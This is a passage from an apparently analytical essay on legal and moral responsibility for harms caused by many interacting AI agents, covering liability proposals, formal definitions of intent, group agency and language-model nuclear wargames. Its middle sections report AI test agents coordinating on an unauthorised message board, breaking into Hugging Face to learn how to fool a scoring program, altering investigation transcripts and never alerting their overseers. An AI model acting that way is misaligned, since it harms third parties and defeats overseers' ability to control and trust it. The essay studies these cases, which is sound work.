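In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. They treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. They then use a graph to trace how developers, deployers and users influenced the result. In their leading example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's general request proves very little, but the system's design may show that someone chose to leave out a safeguard.

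The graph for the clinic would have ten equal arrows pointing at one outage. The agents pursued appointments and probably didn't predict a crash. They all lacked the random delay that would have served as a safety feature, so a court could attribute the same small omission to ten developers. It would then need Hand's formula again to decide whether the omission was careless. Tracing can reveal a culpable choice that an AI system's autonomy has hidden, but only if someone made one. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different theory of agents. It suggests that a chain of responsibility among many AI agents may have no unique end, and that the parties will need to reach a compromise more often than they need to identify a culprit.

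### Strict liability and insurance

The alternative is strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended it for AI developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable and cancel contracts that force others to cover a developer's losses. The institute argues that this would encourage developers to make models safe before release.

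Strict liability can solve the problem that negligence could not solve at the busier clinic, provided that each developer pays a share of the damage whether or not its agent's query would have made the difference. On a morning when all ten agents query the service, a tenth of the damage is $200. A random delay costs its user only $30, so each developer has good reason to include one.

The main objection to such a rule is that it may deter useful activity. Whether it does depends heavily on the size of each developer's share. Suppose no precaution is possible, and each agent is worth $300 a day to its user. Together the ten are worth $3,000 and cause $2,000 of damage, so it is better to have them than not. If each developer pays $200, all ten agents can stay on the market. But if each has to pay the full $2,000 and can't recover any of it from the others, all ten developers will withdraw their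 agents.

Liability can be too high even when a developer is charged only its right share. If a developer can charge only $150 for an agent worth $300, a bill of $200 drives the developer out of business, although the agent does more good than harm. Supporters of strict liability can reply that otherwise the man with the infected hand bears the loss for other people's convenience. The strength of the objection depends on how much of a product's value its developer can collect, and on whether the claimant can recover the full amount from each of several developers or only once.

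Insurance would make liability costs more predictable and ensure that there was money to pay them. An insurer that covered many agents might also notice a pattern that no single owner could see, and charge less for agents that take turns. But insurance works best when losses are independent. If thousands of agents run on one model and fail together, the claims all arrive at once, and an insurer may respond by excluding this kind of harm. Someone would also still have to decide which developers' insurers pay, unless all of them contributed to a common fund. A common fund would compensate victims without a long dispute about causes, but if everyone paid the same, it would give each developer little reason to take care.

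Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, would bring strict liability into criminal law, making users liable for risks that are common knowledge. The paper's cases involve AI agents that plan crimes and hire people to carry them out. The rule could be very harsh if applied more widely. By the third Monday, everybody in town knows about the crashes, so a patient could commit an offence by trying to see a doctor.

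### The law in December 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules for AI. As Stanciuc reports, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. This makes it more important whether existing law can cover a harm with many creators. The table lists the main new laws and proposals in Europe and the United States.

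| Law or proposal | Status | Does it require fault? | Does it address harm from several developers' systems at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | No, but the product must be defective | Partly, through joint and several liability |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Yes | No |
| AI LEAD Act | US Senate bill | For some claims | No, only a developer and a deployer of the same system |
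| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | US Senate bill | Yes, recklessness or negligence | No rule reported |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | US House draft | No | No rule reported |
| SAFE AI Act | US discussion draft | Not intent; no further fault standard reported | No rule reported |

The Product Liability Directive comes closest to helping someone like the injured man. It treats software, including AI, as a product. He would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. A lawyer could argue that an agent which takes no account of other agents is not as safe as the public is entitled to expect. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured man can recover all of it from any one of them.

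He would still need to show that each company's agent was a cause. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court can presume a causal link that seems likely. But a defendant can rebut the presumption, and in a country that applies the but-for test strictly, it might do so by pointing to the other nine queries. The directive wouldn't help the clinic, because it covers personal injury and damage to private property and data, but not a business's financial losses.

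The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to link a defendant's fault to what an AI system did. But the claimant would first have had to establish that fault, so the directive would have done little when everyone behaved reasonably. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU's AI Act doesn't address this problem either, because it never mentions multi-agent risks, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out.

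In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would allow people to sue developers over AI products in federal court. It offers four grounds for a claim, according to Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by product-liability lawyers: two forms of negligence, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says that a deployer could be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and that the two could be jointly and severally liable if each contributed to the harm. These rules divide responsibility along one product's supply chain, but they don't specify how to divide it among ten developers whose products arrive at the same moment.

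Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the Hawley-Murphy bill, a response to agents that hack, would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable. According to 葉, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause damage recklessly. This lower standard would matter for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already lets some victims sue, but it excludes claims that software was negligently designed. The clinic's agents didn't hack anything, so the bill would probably not change their case.

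Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The man with the infected hand is such a third party, but he would still have to identify which developer's agent had harmed him. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That wording seems a better fit for an agent that does something its developer didn't want than for one that books an appointment as instructed.

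Companies whose agents deal with each other regularly could settle some of these questions by contract, agreeing in advance who will pay for what. But a contract can't settle the claims of people who never signed it, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that they have to rely on the common law. It also notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which advises on how English law applies to new technology, has left open how such contracts would interact with negligence and vicarious liability when several AI agents are involved.

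## Whose intent counts when AI agents act together?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given each agent a problem from a difficult cybersecurity test and expected it to work alone. But roughly 1,200 agents, including those 700, found one another on a message board that agents had set up without permission, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

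Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company learned of the break-in only about a week later. But the attack was not a simple mechanical failure either. The agents often noted in their written reasoning that attacking a real company had nothing to do with their task, and most of them carried on. Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that alerted it.

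METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated independently. They told Forlini that the agents could already produce an answer to any problem in the test, but expected the scoring program to reject answers they had got by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked so that they could fool it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the program did not check how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

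"Misuse" is the wrong word for the break-in, because no person was trying to harm Hugging Face. "Accident" technically fits its definition, since the agents behaved in a way OpenAI did not want. But it groups the break-in with the cleaning robot's broken vase, which the robot was not trying to break. "Misalignment" comes closer, because many of the agents knowingly acted against OpenAI's wishes. But the term describes one system at a time, and these agents did together what they had not managed separately. The break-in still counts as an emergent multi-agent harm, because the definition of that term depends only on what people and organisations intended.

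Intent might lie with the principal, with each agent or with the group. The intent of the principal, OpenAI, is the easiest to settle, because it wanted to measure what its models could do. It may have been careless, since one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but carelessness is a lesser degree of fault than intent. Whether an AI agent or a group of them can intend anything depends on what intent requires.

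### Intent without consciousness

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes roughly that someone intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action made no difference to it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this idea, proposing that an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that action guaranteed to cause the outcome too.

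In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still light the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will.

Neither definition mentions feelings or consciousness. To have intent, an agent needs only some options, beliefs about their results, and a way of ranking those results. We can therefore ask whether a pharmacy chain's AI agent intended the independent pharmacist's shortage. In week 10 of the antibiotic example, each chain's agent ordered 95 crates and the pharmacist ordered 10. Suppose one chain's agent could have ordered 50 instead, and ranked its options only by how many crates its chain would receive.

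| What we guarantee | Chain's delivery if the agent orders 95 | Chain's delivery if it orders 50 | Is ordering 50 just as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.5 | 32.3 | No |
| The chain gets 47.5 crates | 47.5 | 47.5 | Yes, so the agent intends the delivery |
| The pharmacist gets only 5 crates | 47.5 | 32.3 | No, so it doesn't intend her shortage |

Now suppose the chain had told its agent to put the pharmacist out of business, and the agent ranked its options only by how little she received. The agent would then intend the shortage, because if she were guaranteed to get just 5 crates whatever it ordered, it would rank an order of 50 as highly as one of 95. The order and the deliveries are the same in both versions, so a log of the orders alone can't show whether the agent intended the shortage.

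The two definitions differ over outcomes that an agent can't influence. Ward and colleagues imagine an algorithm that earns money whenever someone watches its videos, and earns the most when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. They point out that the algorithm can intend the views it gets from sleeping users under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, even though it did nothing to put them to sleep. Their own definition rules this out, because an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if it believes its decision affects that outcome.

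This repair creates a problem when many agents act together. Suppose ten people want to crash the clinic's booking service, and all ten send a query at nine. The service would still have crashed if any one of them had stayed out. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, none of them intentionally caused the crash, just as none of them caused it under the law's but-for test. That conclusion is strange, because all ten wanted the crash and acted to bring it about. The definition covers a single decision-maker, and a case like this seems to require an intention that belongs to the ten together.

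### Testing what an agent is trying to do

An AI agent's beliefs are usually hard to examine directly, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test. The tester makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes what it does. The researchers told GPT-4, now an old model, to make a user say "banana". It gave hints about a long yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept giving hints. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

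The test can mislead because a tester who means to change one fact about the situation may also change the model's beliefs or goals. GPT-4 translated some dangerous instructions from French, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive they described. Taken naively, this means that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the added sentence may have made it put more weight on avoiding harm.

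An incident at OpenAI happened to provide something like this test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the cybersecurity test. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. We would expect this if agents broke the rules to pass and had little reason to do so when they could pass honestly. But agents with harder problems probably also worked for longer and had more time to find the board, so this isn't a clean experiment.

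Ward and colleagues' definition of intent includes the necessary steps towards a goal, so if the agents broke in to learn about the scoring program, they also intended the break-in. It is less clear that they intended to harm Hugging Face. They probably did not intend the repair bill, because they would still have wanted the information if the company had been certain to face the same bill anyway. But losing control of its systems also harmed the company, and that harm is hard to separate from the break-in.

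Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same difficulty in a version of the well-known trolley problem. Someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. If the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, the person intended the collision but not the death. If it treats them as one event, the person intended the death. The formal definition is precise, but its result depends on how the case is described.

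### The objection that this is only a description

Murray Shanahan, a researcher in AI and cognitive science, has warned against applying words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" to language models, because they encourage people to treat the models as human. Ward and colleagues reply that a behavioural test gives these words a precise meaning, so people can use them without assuming anything about whether the models have an inner life.

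But they acknowledge that their behavioural test covers a very broad range of systems. Even a thermostat seems to pass, because it turns the heating on when a room is cold and would leave it off if something else were certain to keep the room warm. They answer that it is more appropriate to talk of intent the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent. A thermostat has one response to one reading, but the agents in the July incident set up a new message board after OpenAI wiped the old one, which is much harder to explain without mentioning a goal.

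A useful description of the agents' intent may be enough for preventing harm. If the agents broke in because they could not pass and would not give up, rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible should help. OpenAI has begun to train its models this way. The same training would not help with a random fault. The definitions can establish what an agent was trying to do, but they cannot establish that it deserves blame, just as nobody thinks a thermostat deserves punishment for overheating a greenhouse.

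### Intentions that belong to a group

Two friends carrying a sofa upstairs are acting together, unlike two strangers who happen to climb the same stairs. The philosopher Michael Bratman explains the difference with three conditions, set out in the course notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science. First, each friend intends that the two of them carry the sofa. Second, each intends that they do so because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together, so one can't plan to use the stairs while the other plans to use the window. Third, all this is common knowledge between them.

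These conditions are sufficient, so a group that doesn't meet them might still share an intention. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) also limits the account to small groups with nobody in charge. This includes two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. Bratman has people in mind, but in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022) he argues that the ability to plan, along with certain other elements, is enough for acting together, so AI agents that plan might qualify.

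The table compares the accounts by OpenAI and Axios with Bratman's conditions.

| What the account requires | Evidence that the agents met it | Evidence that they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that the group act | Some put aside their own problems to gather information and access for the group | Others saw what was happening and refused to take part |
| Their plans fit together | They divided up the work, and held off when one of them asked | Some ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way |
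| Common knowledge | They could read one another's messages | Few can have followed all 70,000 messages and files |
| Nobody is in charge | They could veto each other's proposals | One agent assigned jobs across the group |

Small teams among the agents may well have shared intentions in Bratman's sense, but the 700 as a whole did not. In one exchange, an agent held back because the attack was outside its task. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead, which is closer to obeying an order than to acting on a shared intention.

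The two petrol stations whose programs never communicate don't come close to meeting the conditions. Each program pursues its own station's profit, and neither intends that "we" keep prices high. But each may intend that the other's price stay high. A station would earn more by cutting its price if its rival's were certain to stay high, so its reason for not cutting is to keep the rival's price up. By Ward and colleagues' definition, a program that understood this would intend the rival's high price. Even if both programs did, they wouldn't share an intention, just as two drivers who each slow down to avoid a collision haven't agreed on anything.

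### Groups as agents

Some groups seem to have views of their own. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent if it forms beliefs and aims and acts on them fairly consistently. The group's views can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three trustees will close a village hall only if the roof is unsafe and the village can't afford to repair it.

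| | Is the roof unsafe? | Is the repair unaffordable? | Should the hall close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the trustees vote on every question, they will contradict themselves as a group, although each of them is consistent. One way to avoid this is to vote only on the reasons and accept the conclusion they imply. The hall then closes even though two of the three trustees think it should stay open, so the decision belongs to the committee rather than to a majority of its members.

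In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that certain organised groups can bear responsibility that does not reduce to that of their members. He and Pettit hold that a group can be responsible only if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge what is at stake, and controls what it does.

The agents on the message board met some of these requirements. They faced a significant choice, and some debated whether particular tactics were ethical. They also had a hierarchy and some management rules. But they had no reliable way of turning conflicting views into one decision. A veto sometimes worked, but at other times agents ignored each other, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. They were at most a loose and temporary group agent. OpenAI, which has officers, procedures and a bank account, fits List and Pettit's theory much better. The petrol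 stations don't fit it at all, because they have no procedure for making joint decisions.

Not everyone accepts that groups are agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's view with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals align their intentions. For the July incident, the choice between these views matters less in practice than it might seem, because the group had no money to pay a fine and shutting down the test would have ended the group.

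### Emergent agency

Hammond and colleagues use the term "emergent agency" when a collection of agents has goals or abilities that its members lack. No termite can build a mound alone, and it would be odd to say that any termite aims to, but a colony builds mounds reliably. Their AI example is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts, but together they gradually shift users' political views. Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a group only if doing so helps predict its behaviour, so their approach is open to an objection like Shanahan's.

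In 2025, they called the idea speculative and knew of no example among advanced AI agents. The break-in at Hugging Face may now be an example, at least of emergent abilities. According to OpenAI, the agents achieved far more by pooling their work than any one of them might have alone. The case for an emergent goal is weaker, because many agents aimed to fool the scoring program for their own benefit. But some stopped reasoning about their own problems and began to collect access and information that might be useful to the group, which looks more like a collective goal.

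*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers a way to measure whether agents form an integrated group or just a collection. Language-model agents played a guessing game without direct communication and with very little feedback on the group's results. When Riedl gave each agent a persona, the agents settled into stable, distinct ways of playing. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their contributions began to complement each other toward the shared goal. The wording of a prompt can therefore help turn a collection of agents into something like a team, even when they can't communicate directly.

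Groups of language models are easier to study than termites in one respect. As *Conversable Complexity* (2026) points out, they communicate in ordinary language, so researchers can read their messages and question the models. The July investigators relied on such records, but agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. There was also so much material that the investigators used AI agents to read it, and Axios reports that these agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong.

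### Many hands

Even if a group isn't an agent, people may want to know how much responsibility each member bears. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of deciding this "the problem of many hands". So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result, although the group as a whole clearly is.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the problem with a fishing fleet. Their measure of blame starts with how much a person's action raised the probability of the harm compared with an alternative. They reduce the blame if the alternative would have left him worse off. A skipper who is almost certain that the others will overfish can hardly change the outcome, so he gets very little blame. The fleet gets a blame score close to 1 because the skippers could have saved the fish together.

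At the busier clinic, where each of the ten agents queries with a probability of 0.9, one query raises the chance of an outage by only 0.7 percentage points. Before any reduction for cost, each agent's blame is therefore 0.007, and the ten scores add up to about 0.07. Together, the ten patients could have prevented an outage that had a 99.8% chance of happening, so their score as a group is about 1, far more than the sum of the individual scores.

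In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". The maker can't predict what such a machine will do after it has learned from experience, and the operator can't fully control it, so it seems unfair to blame either. In a talk announced on TU Delft's *Collectives and AI systems*, Hein Duijf compares such technological gaps with collective gaps, in which many people's actions add up to a harm. The clinic has only a collective gap, since everyone knows what the agents will do, but the break-in at Hugging Face appears to have both.

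That appearance may be partly wrong. The agents surprised OpenAI, but the company had chosen to run them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and had seen early warning signs. People can be responsible for leaving a machine unsupervised even if they did not predict what it would do. Working out what happened is a more lasting problem. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes an agent dividing a task among thousands of other agents, until no person can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

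List (2021) compares AI systems with organised groups, which also pursue goals without being human. He proposes closing the gap in advance by having regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it capable of moral behaviour or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that moral AI is too much to ask, given the technical difficulties, and that there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also questions the liability agreements, finding them plausible only where a group is already responsible for independent reasons.

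In 2016, the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a different approach, which he called "faultless responsibility". It concerns harms that result from many actions that are morally neutral or nearly so. By default, he would hold everyone in the network that produced the harm fully responsible, whatever they intended, and excuse those who could show they were not involved. The aim is to give everyone a reason to change the network, not to find someone to condemn. All ten patients would be responsible for the clinic's outage and would have a reason to press for agents that take turns. This resembles strict liability and has a similar weakness. It works only if people know about the rule and can do something about the harm, and a patient who has never heard of the service's limit can do very little.

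### Measuring each agent's share

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a formula that doesn't drop to nearly zero when a harm has many contributors. An agent's degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + *m*),

where *m* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's own action decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters was decisive, so *m* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If she wins 11–0, five others would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

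At the clinic, an agent's query is decisive when exactly six agents send one. If all ten send one, four others would have to stay away to make a given agent's query decisive, so each agent's responsibility is 1/5.

| Agents that query at nine | Others that would have to stay away first | Each agent's responsibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1/3 | 2.7 |
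| 10 | 4 | 1/5 | 2 |

Four extra agents therefore reduce each agent's responsibility, whereas the but-for test would remove it. The agents' shares don't add up to 1, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) stresses that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities. A court could not charge each of the ten patients a fifth of the bill, because together they would pay for the damage twice.

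Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the responsibility an agent should expect to have, given its beliefs before it acts. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

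We can work out the same figure for a patient who knows the service's limit and the other agents' habits.

| Blame for one query | Each agent queries with probability 0.5 | Each agent queries with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, before any reduction for cost | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 0.36 | 0.26 |

As the habit spreads, blame falls almost to zero under the first measure, but only by about a quarter under the second. Chockler and Halpern's measure is therefore closer to the ordinary view that people aren't excused just because many others did the same thing. But a patient who doesn't know the service has a limit has no reason to expect an outage, so her degree of blame is 0. Chockler and Halpern note that a court might instead use the beliefs she should have had.

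Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and each agent's alternatives out of their measure of responsibility. If one of the ten queries came from a saboteur, he would have a responsibility of 1/5, the same as each of the nine patients who wanted appointments. The man with an infected hand would get the same score for sending an agent as someone booking a routine check-up, although waiting could harm him far more. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure does account for that harm, but neither measure is enough alone.

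The result also depends on whose actions we include. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the team would then have stopped the test, running it without such monitoring was decisive, and OpenAI's responsibility is 1. The agents' shares are harder to calculate because some contributed much more than others. If the attack had needed any 100 of the 700 agents, each agent's responsibility would be 1/601. An agent that joined knowing the attack was unauthorised would get the same fraction as one that never considered whether it was authorised.

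## Could harm that no one intends become catastrophic?

The harms described so far have mostly been limited or reversible. The clinic could restart its booking service, and share prices largely recovered on the afternoon of the Flash Crash. A catastrophe would be both enormous and hard to undo. Researchers have described two ways people and AI systems might cause one without anyone intending it. States might escalate a dispute into nuclear war, or people might gradually hand over so much of the economy and government to AI systems that they could no longer take back control.

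### Crossing a line by mistake

In *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), the research organisation RAND defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Escalation can happen in three ways.

| Type | Did leaders intend the act? | Did they intend to escalate? | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Yes | Yes | American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965, meant as a warning of worse to come | Deterrence |
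| Inadvertent | Yes | No | The advance of United Nations forces into North Korea in 1950 | Finding out where the other side's thresholds are |
| Accidental | No | No | German bombers hitting London by mistake in August 1940 | Training, reliable equipment and clear orders |

Suppose a country deliberately sends a warship to within 15 miles of a rival's coast. Its admirals expect the rival to object only at 12 miles, where territorial waters begin. But the rival has a missile base nearby and has privately decided to treat any warship within 20 miles as preparation for an attack, so the admirals escalate without knowing it.

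The political scientist Barry Posen warned in the 1980s that a conventional war in Europe between NATO and the Soviet Union could become nuclear even if neither side intended it. NATO would probably attack Soviet air-defence radars and submarines, including some submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders might then fear that they were losing their ability to retaliate, and use nuclear weapons while they still could.

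In the Korean War, American leaders dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, while China thought its warnings had been clear. Historians long assumed that China's threshold for intervening was American forces approaching its border at the Yalu River, but later research in Chinese records suggests it was their crossing the 38th parallel, much further south. A general could easily miss such a threshold during a war, since historians took decades to locate this one.

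Threats can't prevent inadvertent escalation, because the people responsible don't realise they are making a choice. RAND advises explaining thresholds to the adversary instead, but doing so can reveal a weakness. An American academic could point out that the Soviet Union might feel vulnerable to a first strike, but Soviet leaders could hardly say so themselves.

The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* objects that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a good argument against the idea that a stray missile will start a war by itself. It is weaker against Posen's argument, in which leaders authorise every step. China chose to enter the Korean War, but the Americans who provoked its intervention had not wanted to fight China. Similarly, a nuclear war could begin when someone orders a single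 weapon fired, hoping that one will be enough and not intending the exchange that follows.

### Crisis simulations with language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how three language models would behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

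In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, a model threatened a strategic strike, the kind that could destroy a country. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

A model's behaviour depended partly on its opponent. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without going beyond nuclear threats and displays, but when it played Claude, the crisis passed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only against copies of itself would have missed this, although one game of each kind is very little evidence. Deadlines also mattered, as GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline.

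All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. Under the game's accident rule, any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen. Only the side responsible learned that the escalation was an accident. The other two times, the rule turned GPT-5.2's choices, a final warning and a large but limited nuclear campaign, into all-out war.

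*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post about the study, objects that some of the totals mix these accidents with the models' own decisions. Payne explains the accidents in the text, but he still writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war. Under the accident rule, the chance of at least one accident after ten nuclear-level moves is between 40% and 80%, so a leader who relies on limited nuclear moves is taking a large risk even if each one seems controlled.

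The scoring may explain much of the aggression. Territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated further, so a side that conceded usually lost territory. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a looser game in which AI players could make any move and set their own goals. Two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute avoided war, and did so again when one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms.

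League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame training texts that contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson admit that they can't tell which explanation is right, because they ran each version only a few times.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected much more data on a simpler task. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

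Payne's 95% is much higher, but it is for whole games. These lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. Repetition could therefore explain up to half of the gap, and the design of the game and the players' reactions to each other presumably explain the rest.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official who asked a question only once would not see this inconsistency. The inconsistency would also make inadvertent escalation harder to avoid, because a rival can't learn where a threshold is if the advice behind it changes between runs.

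These results don't show what real states would do. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) disclaims the idea that models directly mirror human leaders. The simulations are more useful as tests of the models, since they show how much a model's advice can change with a deadline or an instruction to win. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended wargames should be used this way, and that games run with language models shouldn't inform military policy without an auditable safety case.

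### From a simulation to a war

AI can help turn a dispute into an unintended nuclear war only if four steps occur: one side crosses a threshold without knowing it, the other side responds in a way that crosses another, leaders fail to interrupt the exchange, and someone uses a nuclear weapon. Korea shows that the first two steps can happen. No state has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, though Payne points out that eighty years is a short record and that luck may have played a part.

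AI could make the middle steps more likely. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that it will speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges it "somewhat likely" that AI in proxy wars will raise the risk of war between great powers. The paper does not resolve several counterarguments, including that AI might improve early warning and that rivals de-escalated during the Cold War.

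Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That should stop software from launching a missile, but software could still give false information to the person who decides. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst had produced the report with a language model, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). The military prepared to intercept the ship, and officials found the error shortly before the operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

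The false report was an ordinary accident involving one AI system. If the interception had gone ahead, the Americans would have thought they were stopping a nuclear shipment, while China would have seen an unprovoked attack on its ship. Biddle suggests that this could have led to human extinction. It could have, but only if several people on both sides had then made further bad decisions.

### The production web

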